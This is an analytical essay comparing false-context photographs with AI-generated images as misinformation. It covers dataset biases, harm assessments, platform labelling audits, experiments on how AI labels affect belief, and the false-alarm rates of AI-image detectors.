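Some false-context photographs are never counted because nobody can find the original. Dufour and colleagues noticed that nearly every fact check that mentioned a reverse image search reported a successful one, but searches surely fail more often than that. A fact checker who suspects that a photograph is old but can't prove it will probably move on to another claim, so published fact checks leave out the hardest cases. Unmarked AI-generated pictures can go uncounted in the same way.

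Platforms take down some of the evidence too. Links in fact checks break fastest just after publication, and Dufour and colleagues expect the most harmful posts to disappear most often. CONVEX has the same problem on a larger scale. About 41% of the notes that matched the image keywords are missing from the final dataset because the posts were deleted, were unavailable or had no image. Nobody knows whether AI-generated pictures were more or less likely to be lost this way.

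The choice of which posts get Community Notes depends partly on the interests of the volunteers who write them. Chrysidis and colleagues cite research which found that the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 58% of notes. If these contributors prefer to trace old war footage, the dataset will contain a lot of it. Volunteers can also be wrong, particularly when they rely on a chatbot. EDMO reported that during the Iran war, Grok misidentified real footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, as coming from Pakistan or Afghanistan. A note based on that answer would have caused a genuine video to be counted as false context. Such errors probably have little effect on the total, since fewer than 1% of the notes on false-context images or videos name an AI tool.

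These biases don't all skew the results in the same direction, and they seem unlikely to explain why false context leads in both collections. Professional fact checkers and volunteers on X have different habits, and the two datasets were sorted using different methods. Dufour and colleagues also cite an earlier study of COVID-19 misinformation in which false context was much more common than altered content.

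The size of the lead is less certain. A random sample of everything people post wouldn't depend on what fact-checkers chose to check. Dufour and colleagues describe one such study, in which Yang and colleagues annotated a random sample of political images from Facebook. Yang's team identified much the same types, including doctored pictures and images attached to misleading posts, but didn't break them down further. Repeating the study now, with a separate count for AI-generated images, would be expensive because most posts aren't misleading. If 2% of a sample of 10,000 images were misleading, for example, there would be only 200 to classify, which is enough to distinguish a share of 60% from one of 45% but not from one of 55%.

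## Whether the most common kind does the most harm

False context is the most common kind of misleading image, but it may not do the most harm. "The main harm" could mean the largest number of misleading images, the most views, the most people left with a false belief, or the worst consequences, such as violence or lost money. The counts from fact checks and Community Notes measure only the number of images.

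### How the ranking can change

Suppose a platform carries 100 misleading images in one week, with these invented results.

| Kind | Images | Views | People misled | Money lost | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False context | 60 | 600,000 | 60,000 | £0 | 3 |
| Edited | 25 | 400,000 | 80,000 | £0 | 0 |
| AI-generated | 15 | 900,000 | 45,000 | £200,000 | 0 |

The AI-generated images get the most views, but many viewers recognise them as fakes. The edited images mislead the most people despite getting the fewest views. One AI-generated advertisement for a bogus investment accounts for all the money lost, £200,000. One old photograph, captioned as showing local kidnappers, leads a crowd to attack and injure three strangers. Each kind comes first on at least one measure, so anyone who wants an overall ranking has to decide how to weigh the lost money against the injuries.

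Two of the 100 images cause all the financial and physical damage. If the platform removed half of the images at random, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of removing both. A policy can therefore remove many misleading images without preventing much of the serious harm.

### Which kind gets more views

AI-generated posts spread somewhat further than other misleading posts. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) examined 91,452 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, all with a Community Note that raters had found helpful. A language model used the notes to classify 4,577 of the posts, about 5%, as AI-generated. The researchers compared these with the rest, before and after adjusting for media type, month, and the account's followers, age and verification.

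| Measure | AI-generated posts, unadjusted | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8% more | 10% more |
| Reposts | 21% more | 11% more |
| Likes | 49% more | 34% more |

An 8% advantage in average views would raise the AI-generated share only from 5.1% of posts to about 5.5% of views, so other kinds of misleading post received nearly all the views over those two years.

The comparison group includes edited pictures and posts with no picture at all, so the results don't show how AI-generated images performed against false-context ones. The classification was also imprecise. Three research assistants checked a sample of 400 posts, and on average they saw AI content in 75% of those the model had classified as AI-generated and in 22% of the rest. Such errors would tend to make any real difference between the groups look smaller. The data end in January 2025, and AI-generated images have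 since become more common and make up a disproportionate share of the most viral posts in CONVEX.

News coverage of the Iran war often gave view counts for AI-generated fakes. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that AI videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks. Without a similar total for recycled footage, readers can't tell from that figure which kind reached more people. Brookings also says that X pays some users by the number of views their posts get, which is as much a reason to repost old footage of an explosion as to generate a fake one.

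### Which kind people believe

Drolsbach and Pröllochs also had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, rate the believability and harmfulness of 3,000 of their posts, half of them AI-generated. It rated 45% of the AI-generated posts as highly believable and 32% as having low believability, compared with 42% and 30% of the others. Scoring the three levels as 1, 2 and 3 gives both groups an average of about 2.1, so the researchers' conclusion that AI-generated posts are slightly less believable is doubtful. The model gave the top harmfulness rating to 10% of AI-generated posts and 11% of the others.

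In any case, these ratings are weak evidence about belief. The researchers had told the model that all the posts were misleading, and the model estimated what a general audience might accept rather than measuring what anyone believed.

In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) tested 212 people in the United States. The participants saw 20 AI-generated images with false headlines and 20 real photographs with true ones, on subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. They rated how realistic and surprising each image was, then how much evidence it provided for its headline, and later how much they believed the headline.

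On scales from 0 to 10, each extra point participants gave an image for realism went with 0.36 more points of belief in a false headline, and each extra point for evidence went with 0.29 more, if the other ratings were the same. Surprisingness made no difference. After the researchers told participants which headlines were false, average belief in those headlines fell from 4.1 to 2.1, and the image's realism no longer predicted belief.

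These results suggest why false-context photographs might persuade people. A real photograph should score well on realism, and a well-chosen one, such as the picture of Hezbollah's exercise, seems to provide strong evidence for its caption. But better generators can match that realism and produce a picture to fit any headline, whereas someone reusing a photograph has to find one that fits. Guo and colleagues didn't compare generated images with miscaptioned photographs, since every real photograph in their experiment came with a true headline. Participants also rated the evidence after reading the headline, so the result for evidence may partly reflect higher ratings from those who already found the headline plausible.

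In their Austrian experiment, Weikmann and colleagues compared real video in a false context with a deepfake and a crude edit, and only the deepfake and the crude edit left viewers with a false belief. No equivalent experiment seems to exist for still images. A fair test would show the same false headline to some people with an old photograph and to others with a generated picture, and repeat this for many headlines, because one well-chosen photograph could easily decide the result. Even that would miss images that people share without expecting anyone to believe them, such as the AI-generated picture of Keir Starmer in a rainbow hijab that *Seeing is believing* (2025) describes as a political signal.

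### Consequences in 112 fact checks of AI content

The most detailed study of consequences covers only AI content. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary et al., 2026), a project by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026. Of these, 66 concerned videos and 46 images. The fact checkers were certain that AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. In the rest, they used weaker wording or didn't assess how likely it was.

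The researchers applied a model of harm that asks three main questions about each claim:

1. Would people who believed it have a substantially false understanding, or would they be wrong only about a detail?
2. Do enough people believe it to bring about a particular consequence?
3. Are those people able to act on it, and might they want to?

The model counts only injuries to someone's interests that others could verify. A false belief doesn't qualify in itself, nor does a passing feeling of fear or anger. Earlier research must also show that similar claims have contributed to similar effects. In practice, the researchers also asked whether acting on a claim would matter at all, and they stopped assessing it once it failed a test.

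| Why a claim had little or no potential for harm | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only about a detail | 17 | A fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody, when he really was in custody |
| Acting on it would not matter | 19 | A supercar that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognised as AI |
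| Believers could not act on it, or had no reason to | 6 | A hurricane seen from above, which people far from its path believed |

These 66 entries make up 59% of the total. The other 46 could lead to specific consequences, including unrest, serious abuse, financial loss, damage to health and reduced trust in the police. Elon Musk shared one of them, a picture of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which had more than 1.7 million views. No such incident took place, but the researchers judged that the picture could help trigger or justify violence against migrants.

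Identifying a potential harm requires much less evidence than proving one. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, an AI-generated image showed a man resembling one of the injured, Arsen Ostrovsky, smiling as someone applied fake blood to his face. The replies included antisemitic abuse and threats. The researchers counted this as potential harm to his health but found no evidence of lasting harm. Across the 46 entries, they identified 78 potential consequences. Half of these would affect all or much of society, for instance through gradual changes in political attitudes, which are especially hard to trace to a single picture.

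The classification depends heavily on how the fact checkers judged belief, which they had to do largely from visible responses. People who spot a fake may be more likely to comment than people who believe it, so the fact checkers may have undercounted believers for some of the 24 claims that "too few people believed". Fact checkers also prefer to check harmful claims, which probably biases the results the other way, so a random sample of AI content would presumably contain a smaller share of potentially harmful items.

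The number of views was a poor guide to consequences. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in the House of Commons.

### How the fact checkers identified AI

The researchers also recorded the evidence that AI was involved. Most entries had more than one kind.

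| Evidence | Entries out of 112 |
|---|---|
| Visible or audible glitches | 68 |
| Details that contradict known facts | 63 |
| No credible report of the event | 60 |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
| Watermarks | 36 |
| A statement from the subject or another interested party | 32 |
| Expert analysis | 19 |
| The account's record | 18 |
| An admission by the account | 11 |

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues call watermarks the strongest of these, but they use the word broadly. In 13 cases the watermark was invisible and only Google's SynthID check could find it. Five items had a visible Gemini mark, ten had a mark from another tool, such as Grok or Sora, and the remaining eight had only a written disclaimer or a user's name. Invisible watermarks helped with about 12% of the entries, though the share may well be higher now, because the sample ends two months before OpenAI adopted SynthID.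 The researchers don't report how many of the 46 potentially harmful items had a mark, so we can't tell from their figures whether watermarks help identify the fakes that matter most.

### The missing comparison with false context

The study has no matched sample of false-context images, so nobody can tell whether 41% is high or low by comparison. The model's main questions do not depend on how an image was made. A real photograph of masked men, taken elsewhere but captioned as showing the Birmingham hospital, could have had the same potential to provoke violence.

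False-context images outnumber AI-generated ones by about 3.7 to 1 in CONVEX. If 41% of the AI-generated images were potentially harmful, they would account for more harmful items only if fewer than about 11% of the false-context images were potentially harmful. The calculation is rough because it combines British fact checks with posts on X from around the world, and it counts a lost pension and a slight change in political attitudes as one harm each. Still, it shows that AI-generated images would have to be several times as dangerous, on average, to do more harm than false context. Applying the same model to a matched set of false-context fact checks would be a fairly easy way to find out whether they are.

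### Sexual images and fraud

The 112 entries included no sexual fakes, probably because of how fact checkers work. They look for claims of public interest, while a fake nude of a classmate may circulate in a private chat with no claim attached. Publishing an article about it could also draw more attention to the victim.

The harm model would understate the harm of such images even if fact checkers covered them, because its second question is whether enough people believe the claim, and the humiliation doesn't depend on belief. Real photographs can also humiliate, as when someone shares an intimate picture without consent, though that offence doesn't depend on a false caption. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues include fake sexual content among the categories for which platforms should require disclosure of AI use, but disclosure wouldn't undo the harm.

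Fraud is easier to measure because victims lose a definite sum. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite estimates that online scams and cyber-enabled fraud cost the British economy about £14.7 billion a year, and that individuals lose nearly £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams. Yet they classified only one of their 112 entries under scams, so a count of fact checks is a poor guide to how much money people lose. That entry was a fake BBC article about the financial expert Martin Lewis that promoted a cryptocurrency platform, and some of the people who replied to it seemed ready to sign up.

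The fraud totals include every method, so they don't show how much AI contributes. AI does help fraudsters impersonate people whom victims trust. *AI-fuelled scams build fake experts to manipulate investors* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, describes criminals using AI to produce fake identities, websites, advertisements and press coverage in bulk. But a romance scammer who uses a stranger's holiday photographs under a false name is putting real pictures in a false context. To split the losses between AI images and real photographs in false context, banks or the police would have to record what kind of image each fraudster used.

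### Real photographs dismissed as AI

AI-generated images can also do harm by making people doubt real ones. ISD's *How the specter of AI has distracted from the reality* examined posts about the conflict in Gaza. In its October sample, 62% of the posts that mentioned a specific authentic image or video falsely claimed that AI had generated it. Users argued about the colour of blood or magnified a picture to look for distortions. Some shared wrong results from free detection tools, and a few of those results reached Community Notes. The 62% figure covers people who chose to post about particular images, so it doesn't show how many ordinary viewers had doubts.

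The Reddit forum r/RealOrAI provides a better test because, in some posts, the submitter already knows whether the picture or video is real. The submitter sends the answer privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared the forum's collective verdict with the answer for 285 such posts. The verdict was right 72% of the time. Users wrongly judged 55 of the 166 real posts (33%) to be AI-generated and missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated ones (20%).

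The users also became more suspicious over the year. The odds that they would mistake a real post for AI rose by about 16% a month. They seemed to get better at recognising AI-generated posts at a similar rate, although that trend fell just short of statistical significance. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but more of their mistakes involved taking real pictures for AI.

People submit these posts as a challenge, and visitors to the forum expect to find fakes, so the error rate would probably be lower in an ordinary feed. The users' methods may be more typical. About 70% of their reasoning concerned what they could see or hear, such as lighting or anatomy, and only 4% involved tracing where a picture came from. Supporters of context would say these users chose the wrong method, and the supporters would be right about a real photograph with an earlier published copy.

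Dismissing a real picture can be very useful to someone with a reason to deny what it shows. The OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Donald Trump suggested AI might have fabricated images of the attack on the school in Minab, Iran. The entry treats the use of AI as speculation, and EDMO had already described footage of the devastated school as real. People can also wrongly claim that a photograph is in false context. EDMO's *The first AI war* describes a genuine photograph from Tehran of a body in rubble, which some people said came from Syria.

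This harm is hard to assign to either side's total. The pictures are authentic and their captions may be true, so a count of misleading images could omit them, yet the harm arises partly because people know how good AI-generated images have become. The problem strengthens the case for capture credentials, and also for reliable watermarks, provided that people don't assume every suspicious-looking picture without a watermark is an undetected fake.

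### Whether any of these images matter much

Some researchers think people overstate the harm from every kind of misinformation. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that fears about generative AI are overblown. Producing more false content doesn't mean people will consume more of it, because their attention is limited and most show little interest in unreliable sources. More realistic fakes may also add little, since people who want to deceive already have easy methods that work, such as recaptioning an old photograph.

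Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) and concluded that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that a small group of people who actively seek it out account for much of that exposure. If so, large view counts can be misleading. The posts that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied had more than 200 billion views, but that number means little without the total for everything else on X during the same two years. Many of the viewers may also have believed the claims before they saw the posts.

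Full Fact's 112 entries partly support the sceptics, because most had little potential for harm even though fact checkers had thought them worth investigating. Exaggerated warnings may also do harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research linking alarmist talk about disinformation to lower satisfaction with democracy and more support for restricting speech. Constant warnings about AI fakes could plausibly encourage people to dismiss real photographs.

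Other researchers disagree. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than many people think. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues take a middle position, that particular claims have serious effects in particular circumstances. They point out that average exposure is irrelevant when a claim reaches the one person who can act on it. Two cases illustrate this, though neither depended mainly on a picture. Few South Africans in 2000 had heard of a biologist's false theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy with disastrous results. In the United States, hundreds of thousands of people believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, and one of them attacked the restaurant.

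Their other reply is that small effects add up, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly. Experiments support this effect on belief, but the evidence for lasting changes in attitudes is more limited, and the main study they cite concerns an English tabloid newspaper's campaign on Europe. Reading the same newspaper for years involves much more exposure than scrolling past a few fake pictures, whether recycled or generated.

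The sceptics are most convincing about elections and public opinion, where a picture would have to change many minds to do harm. Their argument is much weaker for fraud, threats against individuals and sexual abuse, where a picture may do harm even if only one person believes it, or nobody does. AI has given people new ways to do all three. False context can also do harm when only a few people in one place believe it, as with the relabelled kidnapping video in rural India that Paris and Donovan describe.

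## What AI marks and labels achieve in practice

A mark on an AI-generated image helps an ordinary viewer only if the generator adds it, it survives copying and reposting, the platform reads it, a label appears, and the viewer responds to the label. Losses compound across these five steps, so if 80% of images got through each one, viewers would respond to a label on only about 33% of them. Nobody seems to have followed one set of images through all five steps, but separate studies cover most of them, and much of the loss happens before a viewer sees a label.

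### Audits of platform labelling

In autumn 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested how well platforms label AI-generated content by publishing 516 posts of it on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms have promised to label such content, but they correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

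Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because each missed one of the three generators. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. Meta's generator records AI origin in an ordinary photo metadata field. OpenAI and Google record it in Content Credentials, but they use different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Instagram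 seems to check the ordinary field and ignore Content Credentials, so it can miss a valid mark on a Google image.

These failures should be fairly easy to fix. IPTC recommends that every generator write the information in both places, and platforms could start checking both. But the audits tested close to the best case, because Indicator uploaded newly generated files from large companies' tools. Screenshots of those images would have lacked the metadata, as would images from generators that add no marks.

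Both audits also predate OpenAI's adoption of SynthID in May 2026 and the European and Californian duties that began in August, so labelling may have improved since, though the first signs were mixed. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published after the laws took effect, reports that seven of the providers it examined seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other providers' detectors, only one recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

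### Labels on misleading posts

Labels are scarcer on AI-generated misinformation. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, found that only 16.5% of it had been visibly labelled by the platform or the account. The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. They drew 500 for each platform in each country, favouring widely viewed posts. Professional fact checkers then identified the false or misleading posts and checked which of those contained AI-generated images or video and whether they were labelled.

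The true figure may be even lower, because the fact checkers could have missed convincing unlabelled fakes more easily than labelled ones.

Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero for the other three platforms. These are probably each platform's contribution to the overall labelling rate of 16.5%, because they add up to nearly that total. They can't be the labelling rates on each platform, because the overall rate can't be higher than every platform's rate. If they are contributions, most of the labelled posts were on TikTok, but the figures don't show what share of TikTok's AI-generated misinformation had a label.

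Even complete labelling would leave most misleading posts untouched. AI-generated images and videos made up 24% of the misinformation in the TikTok sample, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook and less than 5% on X and Instagram. (These percentages include misleading posts that were only text.)

A post can also carry a label that most viewers never see. TikTok shows its label on the video itself, but YouTube usually puts its notice in the video's description. On Facebook and Instagram, viewers have to open a menu on the post to see Meta's "AI Info" label, and someone scrolling past a picture of an invented attack has no reason to do that.

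People may not take in a picture's origin even when the information is beside it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs had a credit, and some AI images had a label. Participants were poor at recalling the picture's origin afterwards.

### How labels change belief

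When people do see a label on a misleading AI image, they usually believe the claim somewhat less, though how much less depends on the wording. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how an image was made with labels about its potential to mislead. In two preregistered experiments in late 2023, a total of 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image that had really circulated, either without a label or with one of several. Participants first said how likely they were to share, like or otherwise respond to the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claim.

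| Content of the label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False", citing independent fact checkers | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | Second | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead | Second | −0.34 |

These effects are modest. If belief follows a normal distribution, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move an average viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and the strongest label would move the same viewer to about the 37th. The "manipulated" label clearly reduced belief more than "AI-generated" did, but the difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance.

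Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post. This is a problem for current policy, because the EU and California require this weaker kind of message, a disclosure that AI made or altered something. A platform could add that a picture may mislead, but somebody would first have to judge the post's claim. AI marks are attractive mainly because software can apply them to every image without that judgment.

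Other researchers have found even less effect. In two experiments with political images, described in *It Works When It Works*, labels changed participants' views about whether a person had made the picture. This happened whether or not the picture was AI-generated. But the labels didn't change how true participants thought the picture was or whether they intended to engage with it. Adding detail to labels may not change engagement much either. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 105 participants found detailed labels more transparent than basic ones but engaged with the images just as much.

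Who issues a correction seems to matter less than one might expect. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (2025), Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam showed 1,018 people in the Netherlands AI-generated images about climate change and immigration. One group saw no correction, while the others saw an AI label, a fact-check label or a community note. Each correction named its source, identified the image as AI-generated and stated that the post was misleading. The researchers had expected fact-check labels to reduce both the image's credibility and belief in the claim more than AI labels would.

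Effectiveness did not differ significantly overall, or for the climate images alone. On immigration, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. This may be because such people are less inclined to dismiss a note from other users than one from professional fact checkers.

Because the wording was so similar, the Amsterdam experiment mainly tested whom people trust. It does not show that an AI label is as good as a real fact check. A real community note on an old photograph might link to the original from 2015, but an AI label provides no equivalent evidence, and a real photograph in a false context would not have an AI label.

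### How labels affect unlabelled photographs

Labelling some pictures could change how much people trust the rest. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, of which 900 have true captions, 60 are false-context photographs and 40 are AI-generated fakes. If the platform labels 20 of the fakes, misleading pictures make up 8.2% of the 980 unlabelled ones, compared with 10% of the whole feed before, so a viewer would be right to trust an unlabelled picture slightly more. But all 60 false-context photographs are still unlabelled, and a viewer who trusts every unlabelled picture slightly more is easier to fool with them.

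In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described an "implied truth effect" in fact-checking, in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. AI labels can lead to a further mistake, since a viewer may assume that an unlabeled image isn't AI-generated and is therefore true. Labels might also draw people's attention to AI and leave them less alert to deception that doesn't involve it.

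The closest test of false-context photographs is by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In April 2025 they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge the claims in 24 posts. Six posts fell into each of four groups:

- real photographs with true claims;
- real photographs with false claims;
- AI-generated images with true claims;
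- AI-generated images with false claims.

The real photographs with false claims included one of the Hyde Park litter that Fazio wrote about and one of a 2014 fire, presented as the destruction of Sean Combs's mansion. One group of participants saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated image, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images, to imitate the errors of a real system.

In a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels helped people reject false claims with AI-generated images. Participants judged these claims correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But participants in the groups that saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images. The researchers conclude that participants used the label as a shortcut for judging whether a claim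 was true. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

For a typical participant and picture, the labels lower the chance of correctly rejecting a false claim with a real photograph by about three percentage points, from roughly 72%. This is a rough estimate from the odds ratios in the researchers' statistical model. The loss is about as large as the 2.8-point gain on labelled AI fakes.

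This matters because false-context photographs are much more common than AI-generated fakes. If 100 people each saw 60 false-context photographs and 16 AI-generated fakes, close to the mix in the Community Notes data, these figures imply that labelling every AI fake would prevent about 45 mistaken judgements and cause about 180.

The balance would probably be better on a real platform. In the labelled groups, half of the pictures had a label, and the instructions had told participants about the labelling system. Few feeds contain so many labels, and people who rarely see one have less reason to infer anything from its absence. The result also rests on only six false-context posts. It is still a serious warning, because a side effect only about a quarter of the estimated size would cancel out the benefit in this example.

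In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a much smaller spillover. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with news photographs of real events. Some participants saw either an "AI-generated" or a "Misleading" label on three of the six AI images. All participants rated whether each event had really happened.

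The two labels each reduced perceived authenticity by a little over 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled pictures by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from 0.014 to 0.100, so the effect is probably real but could be tiny. The increase seemed larger for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

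In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, the real photographs showed real events, so trusting them more was the right response. They measured a general increase in trust but did not test whether it carries over to a photograph with a false caption.

The general increase does seem to replicate. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments in which 11,044 people in total judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI-generated images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. As in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels on text headlines had no effect on unlabelled headlines. Pictures may work differently because people are more used to treating them as evidence.

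There is fairly good evidence that AI labels make unlabelled pictures look slightly more authentic. The evidence that labels make people more likely to believe false captions comes mainly from one experiment. Repeating it with more photographs, and with labels on 5% or 10% of posts instead of half, would cost little compared with labelling everything on a large platform.

Labeling photographs as human-made could make the false-context problem worse. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that in Pennycook's work, adding "verified" labels to true headlines removed the implied truth effect, and they suggest testing a "human-made" label on pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues praise YouTube's "captured with a camera" notice. But a real photograph with a false caption would qualify for either label. Showing the date of the earliest known copy would be safer, as would explaining plainly that an AI label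 doesn't cover old photographs with new captions.

### AI-image detectors and false alarms

Many AI-generated pictures have no mark to read. Watermarks of some kind helped with only 36 of Full Fact's 112 AI cases. When there is no mark, people often turn to an AI-image detector, which guesses from the pixels whether a picture is AI-generated.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five AI-image detectors in spring 2026 (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). It chose 15 authentic images related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, The New York Times and Google Earth, and made two altered versions of each with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. For one version, it asked for better lighting and a tidier background. For the other, it asked for a change that altered the meaning, such as adding a missile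 strike to a picture of a ship. It counted any detector score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

| Detector | Authentic images called AI | Lightly retouched images called AI | Heavily altered images called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 |
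| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's last result both as nine images and as 73.33%, which would be 11.)

The detectors wrongly called authentic images AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%). Rates for individual detectors ranged from zero to 40%, but each was tested on only 15 authentic images, too few to estimate its error rate precisely. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of real photographs would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting all 15 right.

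The two detectors with no false alarms also missed the most heavily altered images, the same trade-off as with a watermark's threshold. A detector may correctly flag AI use in a lightly retouched image, but the event shown may still be real, as with the watermarked picture of the American pilot.

The detectors in NewsGuard's test were right about 87% of the authentic images but only about three-quarters of the heavily altered ones, although NewsGuard's headline is about false alarms. The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports that detectors in an earlier test were also better at recognising real images than fake ones. Even so, most alarms can be false when nearly all the images are real, as in the watermark example.

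Suppose a detector has NewsGuard's average false alarm rate of 13.33% and catches 90% of AI-generated images, a generous assumption. Among 1,000 images, of which 50 are AI-generated, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 127 of the 950 real ones. Only 45 of its 172 alarms would be correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other proportions of AI-generated images.

| AI-generated images per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
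|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 132 | 6% |
| 50 | 45 | 127 | 26% |
| 200 | 180 | 107 | 63% |
| 500 | 450 | 67 | 87% |

A fact checker who tests only pictures that already look suspicious may be in a situation like the last row, where an alarm is useful evidence. A platform that scanned every upload would be much closer to the top of the table, and most of the images it flagged would be genuine photographs. If the false alarm rate fell to 1%, about 83% of alarms in the second row would be correct, so a very accurate detector could be useful even there. The companies' own accuracy figures don't help much in judging how reliable an alarm is. ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy but flagged six of the 15 authentic war images. The chief executive of ZeroGPT told NewsGuard that pictures from conflict zones often have unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, which can mislead a detector.

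Using several detectors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of NewsGuard's 45 images. If the five tools erred independently at the rates in the test, at least one would flag a genuine photograph about 55% of the time. Requiring several tools to agree would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes. Anyone who wants to dismiss a real picture can also try one free detector after another and post only the result that suits them.

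X users shared a single result from Hive, an AI detector, that gave a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated. Some presented the score as support for the rumour that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues suggest that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused the false result. A comparison with other pictures and videos of the same café confirmed that the video was genuine.

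## How well false context can be detected, and where more effort would help

Comparing the Netanyahu video with other pictures of the café settled a question that an AI detector had got wrong. Researchers have been trying for years to automate comparisons of this kind, so that software can find the false captions that marks and detectors miss. Most systems combine three steps:

1. Compare the picture with its caption. If the caption describes a summer beach and the picture shows snow, the software can find the conflict without looking anything up.
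2. Retrieve earlier copies of the picture, along with their captions and the articles around them.
3. Work out whether the earlier date, place and event are compatible with the new claim.

Comparing picture and caption wouldn't have shown that the caption on the photograph of Hezbollah's exercise was false, because soldiers with drawn guns fit a caption about captured towns. Retrieval could have found the Reuters original. The software would then have had to recognise that "May 2023" contradicts "JUST IN" but "Aaramta" is consistent with "southern Lebanon".

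NewsCLIPpings (2021) provided a large test set by pairing real news captions with real photographs that didn't belong to them. COSMOS (2023) looked for conflicts between picture and text using self-supervised learning, which doesn't need people to label examples of misuse. Sniffer (2024) combined a comparison of picture and text with outside evidence and classified 88.4% of NewsCLIPpings examples correctly, according to Jaidka and colleagues.

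### Drafting notes for real posts

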